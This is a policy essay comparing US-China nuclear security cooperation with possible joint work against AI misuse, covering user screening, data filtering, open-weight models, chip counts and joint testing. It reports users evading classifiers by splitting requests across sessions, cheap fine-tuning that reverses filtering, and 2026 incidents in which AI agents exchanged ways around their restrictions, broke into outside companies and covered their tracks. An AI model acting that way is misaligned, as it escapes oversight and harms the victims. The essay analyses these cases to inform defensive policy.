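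The objection applies most strongly to controls on material. Governments can still regulate what companies release or sell abroad. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The two countries can also realistically agree on a shared norm. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), an article from Tsinghua, lists terrorist use of AI among the dangers that neither country can handle alone. But a norm alone did not secure any uranium, and it will not restrain someone who already has a capable model.

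### Screening users instead of containers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check every request, much as a portal monitor checks every truck. A classifier, a program trained to recognize dangerous requests, blocks some of them automatically. Investigators can then look at the account's other activity, as a customs officer examines a suspicious container with a handheld instrument.

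*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by the American company Anthropic, gives the most detailed published evidence on how well this works. It describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In May 2026, a classifier on Anthropic's model Claude blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer had also arranged for other companies' models to answer requests that Claude would refuse. This is the safety arbitrage that Chan describes, and it can happen between two companies in the same country.

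Other cases had mixed results. Classifiers kept a bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which gave limited help by the company's estimate. A group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons got more help from Claude. Safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group hid its purpose by spreading the work over many sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. Screening catches some people, but the share can't be estimated from these cases because Anthropic chose which ones to publish and can describe only the misuse it found.

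Screening AI requests is harder than screening cargo because the danger depends on the user's intent. Plutonium emits neutrons whoever owns it, but a chemist looking for a painkiller and one looking for a poison may ask the same questions about a toxin. Anthropic's classifier largely did not intervene in two toxin projects because the company had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons of mass killing. The company does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm. It concluded that no classifier can reliably tell good intent from bad in such technical work, and that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only to trusted users.

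Trusted access would be closer to a background check on a nuclear plant's staff than to a port detector. Anthropic has already tried this approach to limit hacking risks. In July 2026 it gave only a small number of enterprises access to Mythos 5, reportedly the most capable model for cyber tasks, according to Fortune (2026). But trusted access can also work against cooperation. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, wants companies to deny such biology models to Chinese, Russian and North Korean researchers, as quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026).

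Users can also avoid screening by running an open-weight model on their own computers. One Chinese defense researcher whom Anthropic banned had been using a privately hosted model alongside Claude. Any safeguard for an open-weight model has to be part of the model itself.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Filtering the training data is the closest equivalent to replacing HEU with LEU. Developers remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, hoping the model never learns it.

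*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The researchers searched the training documents for suspicious biological terms, and more than 90% passed. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents. In another, a classifier reviewed some of them so that harmless biology could stay in. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

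The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning, or training the finished models further on new material. Fine-tuning had usually defeated earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text.

Ten thousand steps may sound like a strong defense, but they cost very little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker could reverse this safeguard for less than $100. They start from the reported computing time for four attacks:

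17 hours × 2 chips ÷ 4 attacks = 8.5 chip-hours per attack

They round this up to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. The estimate assumes the attacker has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

Their own experiments used small models trained on proteins instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting how viral proteins behave, but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the ability, for about $80 in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, which is encouraging, but even the largest model had only 3 billion parameters, and developers usually release such biological models openly.

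The comparison between data filtering and reactor conversion is weakest on how hard each is to reverse. Someone who stole Ghana's new LEU core would need an enrichment plant to make it weapons-usable, while someone with a filtered model would need only some computing time and the right text to restore the missing knowledge. The text matters more than the computing, and for many subjects it is already in published papers.

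Newer methods may raise the cost. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. During training they also used some of those documents to push the model repeatedly toward worse predictions about medicine. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to restore a model of about 1 billion parameters to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage was about twentyfold, and only threefold in their smallest model. Even so, the attack was tiny next to the original training, which used about 20 tokens per parameter:

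2.09 million ÷ (1.03 billion × 20) ≈ 0.01%

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could answer questions on the missing subject when given a passage containing the answer. Another technique, applied after training, made this harder, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might pick up a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter missed.

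The Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered material on hacking out of the training text, and out of the practice tasks used later in training, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model it introduced in October 2026. AsiaOne reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor. Ordinary programming probably teaches much of what a hacker needs, so developers cannot remove hacking skills without damaging programming skills.

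### A reactor core in Ghana and a model on Hugging Face

When China took back Ghana's core of about 1 kg of HEU in 2017, the country had no known HEU left. Moonshot could not recall Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same way. In early November 2026 it put the model's weights on Hugging Face, where anyone could download them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Suppose that a month later the company discovered that the model was much more dangerous than it had thought. It could take the following steps:

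1. It could delete the files from Hugging Face. This would stop new downloads there but would leave every existing copy in place.
2. It could ask other websites to delete their copies. The license for the earlier Kimi K3 permits people to modify and distribute the model, TechInformed reports, so under similar terms those websites might have every right to refuse.
3. It could publish a safer version, but nobody would have to switch to it.

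Neither Moonshot nor an inspector could ever count the remaining copies. People who wanted the model for an attack would be the least likely to delete their copies.

The model is also far easier to move. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the whole model is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a download would take

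2.8 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 22,400 seconds, or about 6 hours

Nigeria's old core waited about six weeks for permission to fly over other countries.

The kind of accounting that the Beijing center teaches also would not reveal the theft of a model, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. The company would have to notice the copying itself, for example as an unusual amount of data leaving its network. The nuclear projects could correct past mistakes, such as weak locks or a badly chosen fuel, but nearly all of the protection for an open-weight model has to come before release.

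### Counting chips and data centers

Michael O'Hanlon, a Brookings scholar who also replied to Chan, thinks AI and microbiology will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories lack the "large, distinctive physical footprints" that help inspectors verify arms control. He notes that governments have struggled to devise inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the weapons it bans are physical objects.

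One reply is that governments can find and count the data centers where developers train the largest models on thousands of advanced chips. Chan notes that the most powerful clusters are in the United States and China. Access to the same kind of hardware also limits what people can do with a copied model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had outrun its computing capacity. A criminal with a copy of K3 would still need expensive equipment to run it, and much more to run hundreds of copies at once.

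Model files spread easily, but the ability to use a very large model at scale does not. A joint count of chips could help the US and China track who might be training the next frontier model. It would be less useful against non-state actors, who can rent computing power or use smaller models.

A limit on chips would also lose force over time. K3 turned computing power into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Moonshot's previous model, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. Suppose that two governments decided to watch any site with at least 10,000 chips because a dangerous model required that many. After one such improvement, a developer could build the same model with

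10,000 ÷ 2.5 = 4,000 chips

and stay well under the limit. The IAEA has no such problem with its 25 kg threshold for HEU, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change from year to year.

The United States also knows less about China's chips than it once did. In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, Khalid (2026) cites the head of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, as saying that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Washington cannot use American sales records to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies have when they buy Chinese chips, so it would depend more on what Beijing chose to disclose.

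### Testing models together

The closest AI equivalent of the Beijing center's mock plant is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into.

In July 2026, British and American government testers ran a Chinese model, K3, on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Moonshot had launched K3 as an online service but had not yet released the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), the joint report of Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says a full attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, while GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model for hacking, averaged 11. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work.

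The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so the result may overstate the danger to a well-guarded company. The result was still useful because the two governments learned roughly what K3 could do before anyone could download it. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

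The reason K3 is weaker at hacking is less certain. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which would contain little on advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. Anthropic's safeguards would then have accidentally filtered a competitor's training data. The theory depends on an American accusation that Moonshot denies, and Khalid quotes an expert who doubts that the company had enough time.

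American and Chinese testers could agree more easily on how to run such a test than on what to put in it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, find that shared protocols and verification methods may be suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. They are more cautious about tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which can involve national secrets. The two countries could agree on how many attempts a model gets, whether its safeguards are on and how to report uncertainty, while each keeps its own questions private.

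Even this would differ from the work at the Beijing center, because a better test of a fence sensor mainly helps the defender, while a good test of hacking ability can also be used to train a model to hack better. AI test results also go out of date quickly. Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, so testers would have had to start again.

### Sharing reports on malicious users

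An AI version of the IAEA's incident database would let a company that had banned a dangerous user warn other companies before the user moved to one of them. American companies already do some of this. For example, Anthropic told other affected AI companies and government authorities what it had learned about the platform for life scientists.

Khalid argues that both governments should write rules on what AI companies must detect, record and report. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used Claude against roughly 30 organizations. The company caught the operation itself, and Khalid points out that screening users by nationality would not have stopped it. But the case shows that a shared database could be awkward when one of the governments is a suspect.

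A cobalt-60 source remains the same object after a thief takes it, so its description in the nuclear database stays useful for years. But an AI user can open a new account under another name in minutes. A useful long-term report would have to describe the user's behavior, which might expose private conversations and reveal how the company detects misuse.

Some of the people in these reports may also work for a government that would receive the reports. Anthropic described six cases of work on conventional weapons or related intelligence and procurement, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It linked some of the users to state or military institutions. If Washington told Beijing about a Chinese military researcher, the information would probably help the researcher avoid detection next time.

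Criminals whom neither government protects would be a better place to start. Anthropic also found suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals companies' data and demands payment, using Claude to speed up their attacks. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the Brookings collection, recommends starting with limited projects on specific dangers and building trust through repeated work. Reports on extortion would fit that advice, but they would leave out many of the most capable attackers.

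### AI agents that nobody told to attack

All of these methods assume that a person wants to do harm. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did harm that no terrorist or criminal had intended.

That spring, agents run by OpenAI took over an abandoned German software website and used it as a message board. According to Khalid, they posted about 18,000 times, partly to exchange ways around their restrictions. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents later coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face and then covered their tracks. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that AI systems it was testing had broken into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

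User screening, such as a database of malicious users, would have done little here because the developers were running the systems themselves. Filtering might have helped, since a model with weaker hacking skills can do less damage whether or not a person is directing it. Tests could help too, but they need a secure environment. A guard's mistake in the mock vault near Beijing does not endanger a real vault, whereas Anthropic's systems broke into the three companies while they were being tested.

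In nuclear terms, these incidents fall between safety and security. They began as accidents, since nobody had ordered an attack, but the victims experienced them as break-ins. In their nuclear cooperation, the US and China could leave reactor accidents mainly to regulators while the NNSA and CAEA dealt with theft and smuggling. Officials working on AI would have trouble dividing the subject that way, because a hospital under attack may not be able to tell at first whether a criminal or a runaway agent is responsible.

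This makes the emergency channel that Chan proposes more valuable. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power utility, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered the attack. Khalid wants the two governments to agree in advance on what each should do in such a case. This has some basis in China, where Sun names loss of control over advanced AI as a shared danger alongside terrorist use.

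Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. The company's records of what its agents did would be the best evidence, but they might reveal how its most advanced model works.

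## Political conditions for joint work on AI misuse

Even where a nuclear method has a workable AI counterpart, officials in both countries would have to let specialists try it. Several conditions helped the nuclear work: it stayed with civilian bodies, China wanted to learn what the Americans could teach, both governments controlled the institutes involved, and China owned the results. These conditions hold only partly for AI. Teaching a rival about AI safety can also strengthen its technology, a danger that hardly arose with fences and alarms.

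### Where a civilian line could run

Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that a fairly straightforward line separates peaceful nuclear power from nuclear weapons, and that the IAEA has long experience policing it. AI has no such line, because a model that advances scientific research can also help someone kill.

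Civilian and military nuclear work overlapped. University reactors ran on weapons-usable uranium, and the China Atomic Energy Authority supervised military as well as civilian sites. The two governments settled on which institutions and places were acceptable for cooperation. These included the China Institute of Atomic Energy but not the China Academy of Engineering Physics, and ports and hospitals but not warhead stores. The governments could choose institutions and places for joint work on AI misuse in the same way.

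The obvious civilian body on the American side is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested K3 with its British counterpart. China had no single equivalent in January 2025, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), but several Chinese institutions did similar work. One candidate is Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute that tested 18 models for extreme risks in 2025. Any Chinese partner would have to withstand scrutiny of its military ties by congressional investigators who already count joint research papers.

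The governments could also limit joint work to certain subjects. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate 12 possible topics. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* lists non-state actors, biosecurity controls on models, and AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the topics that best combined value and feasibility. But the former officials rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. Thirteen people from one diplomat's network are a small sample, but the officials' caution deserves attention because they had taken part in government talks with China.

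### What each side could teach

American researchers have worked on the safety of frontier models for longer than Chinese researchers have. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) cites US government research in which standard tricks for getting around safeguards drew harmful answers from the Chinese company DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. The gap may have narrowed since, given Moonshot's efforts to filter K3.1 Pro.

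China has more experience regulating AI. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that over four years it has built a system of compulsory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from companies, universities and government. All three Chinese AI regulations that RAND examined required some form of incident reporting, which is directly relevant to the planned incident line.

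It is less clear that either side wants what the other could teach. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to Geneva in 2024, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Two years later, a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, and the company's chief executive refused. These requests for chips and models were much harder to grant than CAEA's requests in 2010 for help identifying isotopes and treating radiation injuries. Tsinghua CISS, the university's security studies center, writes that Beijing has called for substantive technical engagement but has not published a clear agenda.

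### Private companies and ownership

The NNSA could send experts from the weapons laboratories because the Energy Department owned them. American AI models belong to competing private companies.

Washington can stop those companies from sharing. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government ordered it to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew the model from public use. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the government later lifted the controls on Fable but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. There is much less evidence that Washington could make a company share its methods with China. Beijing, which already requires companies to register and test models, could probably get them to cooperate more easily.

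Kimmel suggests asking companies and scientists for public comments before the talks, as the US government did for a new trade board with China. Negotiators would learn what companies might accept, though the comments would not bind anyone. A simpler solution is to choose work that needs no company's consent, such as tests on models that anyone can download.

Ownership is the easiest condition to meet. Sheehan uses the term "AI safety in parallel" for an approach in which each country improves its own safeguards for its own reasons, and the two compare notes. Each would keep its own staff, computers and tests. But local ownership can leave the other side uninformed. The United States paid for detectors at Yangshan and never received the scanning data. Parallel work therefore needs an agreement on which results to exchange.

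### How safety work can leak capability

The main objection to technical cooperation is that safety research often improves AI systems in other ways. RAND gives two examples besides tests of hacking ability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach Communist Party ideology as well as liberal values. Research into a model's internal workings, which aims to make models easier to check, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips.

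Safety measures can also encourage riskier use. RAND compares them to seatbelts and brakes that let a driver go faster. American officials refused to give Pakistan permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. Similarly, if China's military trusted its AI systems more, it might use them for more dangerous tasks.

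RAND argues that even if China's skilled researchers would discover most of these techniques anyway, a lead of months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument is convincing for unpublished methods but much less so for published ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has been in the open literature since 2017, so an American who explained it in Beijing would give away very little.

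Sheehan proposes weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can calculate such percentages in advance for a new technique.

Cooperation can also reveal weaknesses. Researchers studying how AI-directed hackers might damage a country's digital infrastructure may need the same detailed knowledge of that infrastructure that an attacker would need.

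### Safer and riskier subjects

Bucknall and colleagues ask four questions about each kind of joint research. Could it advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere? Could it help the rival more? Could it expose secrets? Could a participant use it to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software? They judge the first two areas in this table less challenging than the last two:

| Area | Example | Main concern |
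|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors might learn about hardware and its vulnerabilities |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments might bend the standard to their own interests |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner could tamper with it or misuse it |
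| Evaluations | Tests of dangerous abilities | Methods for getting the best performance from a model could help a rival |

The categories are broad. Some shared software for running tests carries little risk, and so do tests for false or biased content.

RAND considers nontechnical subjects, such as incident reporting, risk management and how to run a safety institute, safer than technical ones. The nuclear record gives only limited support to this division, because whether technical work went ahead depended on what it would expose. The two countries worked for years on radiation detection and material accounting, which were highly technical. China refused the joint seismic study, which was also technical, to protect secrets about its past tests.

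That refusal also suggests a risk in verification, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as relatively safe. Although developing a verification method may expose little, using it on a real data center could expose a great deal. American scientists worked on a similar problem with Russia, and in 2000 they demonstrated a device at Los Alamos that gave yes-or-no answers to set questions about a container of plutonium while hiding the detailed measurements. A comparable device for AI might confirm that a training run stayed under a limit without showing how the developer trained the model.

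Knight and Singer would separate what specialists could discuss within each subject from what they could not. Specialists could discuss how to organize a test, but not the exact tricks that make a model misbehave. For a biological test, they could compare laboratory security and choose harmless experiments to stand in for dangerous ones. They could also discuss filters outside a model, but not its inner workings. This approach resembles the use of mock sites at the Beijing center.

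### Starting with older models

One argument from historical precedent is that rivals should begin by cooperating on misuse by non-state actors, and on AI models that are no longer the most advanced. On this view, cooperation against nuclear theft went better than attempts to reduce the danger of war between the major powers. In another precedent, cryptographers from many countries publicly tested the candidates for a common encryption standard, and the winner came to protect much of the world's online banking.

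The nuclear part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the choice of partner mattered at least as much as the choice of threat. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s also dealt with theft, yet they collapsed, and work on much the same techniques resumed in 2005 with civilian partners.

The United States did not always agree to share nuclear security technology, even when it was old. In the early 1960s, it shared basic designs with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Yet the Energy Department later turned down China's request for help with such locks. RAND thinks that a lack of earlier contact between specialists made sharing with China harder.

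For AI, there is a better reason to start with older models. No company can screen what criminals do with a downloaded open-weight model, so work on an older one would address a gap in protection while revealing little about frontier models. But the advantage is temporary, because models a year behind the frontier are also becoming more capable.

### Qi Haotian's conditions

In a reply to Chan, whose proposals include shared safety guidelines and emergency channels, Qi Haotian sets three conditions for feasible cooperation:

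- It should address specific dangers, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, without requiring agreement on political values.
- It should proceed in small, separate steps that build trust through practice.
- It should be compatible with economic development, so that safety rules do not block legitimate uses or widen the technology gap between countries.

The reactor conversions met all three conditions. They dealt with one kind of fuel, proceeded one reactor at a time, and left scientists in Ghana and Nigeria with working reactors.

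Qi also doubts that governments can neatly separate state from non-state actors. Models, data, cloud services and skilled people move across borders, and private companies often stand between government regulators and private users. Promises between governments would leave much of this uncovered, so Qi wants companies and research institutes involved too, much as laboratories and health agencies pass on early warnings of disease.

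Telling criminals from state agents is a more serious difficulty for joint work on AI misuse than it was for nuclear security. American officials had no reason to think that someone stealing a cobalt-60 source in Qingdao worked for Beijing, but a hacker may work for criminals one month and an intelligence service the next. A joint project would be easier to sustain if it dealt with crimes that both governments normally prosecute, such as ordinary fraud.

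### Chip controls

Qi's third condition conflicts directly with the American policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips in order to protect the US lead in AI.

In November 2026 Washington extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. The new rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

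Several American specialists want to keep chips out of the safety talks. The Carnegie Endowment commentary rejects any exchange of "chips for safety," and Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials wanted only that. He argues that a government that adopts safeguards only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favors tighter chip controls, believes even an escalation would not rule out cooperation on safety.

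The removal of Nigeria's uranium in 2018 shows that the US and China can keep security cooperation separate from their wider disputes, and the Shenzhen meeting also went ahead despite the chip rule. But the Nigerian operation was already prepared, while the AI talks have no comparable project under way. Some in China also doubt this separation. Kimmel cites a Chinese state media article that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

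Chip controls also make some joint work more sensitive. A joint count of chips, for example, would help American officials enforce the new rule. The controls also make efficient model designs more valuable to Chinese developers, which strengthens RAND's warning about leaks. A joint project could avoid much of this sensitivity by leaving out chip counts and research on model design.

### The dispute over an agreement

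Knight and Singer want the two countries to agree on a short list of severe dangers and develop common practices for testing and safeguards. They cite He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, China punished him, outlawed such editing without authorization and brought its rules closer to Western ones, at least on paper. The case shows that foreign pressure can influence Chinese safety rules. But China made the changes through its own laws, which supports Sheehan's parallel approach more than a joint agreement.

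McGuire wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think it would be a mistake to treat the talks as a negotiation, and prefer a regular exchange between technical experts. Experience favors starting with the exchange. Sullivan recalls that even the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, although hardly anyone disagreed with its content.

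Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opposes even a dialogue for now. He told Semafor in May 2026 that he was not sure China was trustworthy and thought the talks would probably involve intellectual property theft. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the talks, so the division is not strictly partisan.

Other critics argue that long negotiations suit China because they delay action, and that the two governments may use words such as "secure" and "controllable" differently. They can also cite the promise both governments made during Xi's 2015 visit to Washington not to steal trade secrets through hacking. Kimmel, who favors talks, calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable.

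These objections are strongest against broad promises and access to private models, and much weaker against an exchange of test results on public models. Such an exchange reveals little worth stealing, and each side can check the other's work.

### A joint test of open-weight models

Stephen Casper, one of the researchers behind the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, sees a shared interest in overseeing the most advanced open-weight models. Casper, in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, calls for deeper engagement on the subject. A more modest project could start with older models and measure how well their safeguards survive further training:

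1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a civilian Chinese institute choose four open-weight models, two from each country and all at least a year old.
2. They write 200 requests for help with ordinary fraud, such as a fake letter from a bank.
3. Each institute counts how many requests each model refuses, trains the models further by an agreed method, and counts again. It uses its own computers and pays its own costs.
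4. They exchange results, investigate large differences, and report to their presidents at a meeting about a year later.

The two countries would work on fraud in place of more dangerous subjects, much as the mock vault near Beijing took the place of a real one. The presidential meeting would set a deadline, like the one that sped up work on the training center.

Suppose that the Americans find that one model refuses 180 of the 200 requests at first but only 60 after further training, a fall from 90% to 30%. The normal range of chance variation around the second figure is roughly

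2 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.065, or 6 to 7 percentage points

A Chinese result of 33% would therefore be consistent with the American one. A result of 60% would suggest that one institute had run the test differently or misreported it. Either institute could repeat the test on the same files, a check the NNSA did not have at Yangshan. These results are easy to verify because the files are easy to copy, although this also makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

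American critics could object that the test results would show criminals which model's safeguards are easiest to remove. The institutes could keep the rankings confidential, but they could not fix copies that people had already downloaded. Testing older models on fraud tasks would limit the harm, though criminals might still learn something useful.

Beijing might object that the project singles out China. MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all Chinese models are open and warn that China would see pressure on open models as an attempt to restrain its competitiveness. Testing two American models would only partly answer this objection, because the strongest American models are closed and would not be tested. The institutes would have to agree from the start that the results could not justify a demand that China stop releasing open models.

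The direct gain in security would be small, as it was when China took back 1 kg of uranium from Ghana, so officials would have to defend the project mainly as practice for harder work. The test could also end after one round, as the annual nuclear dialogue did once most of the projects were complete. To make that less likely, the institutes could choose the models for the second round before they reported on the first.
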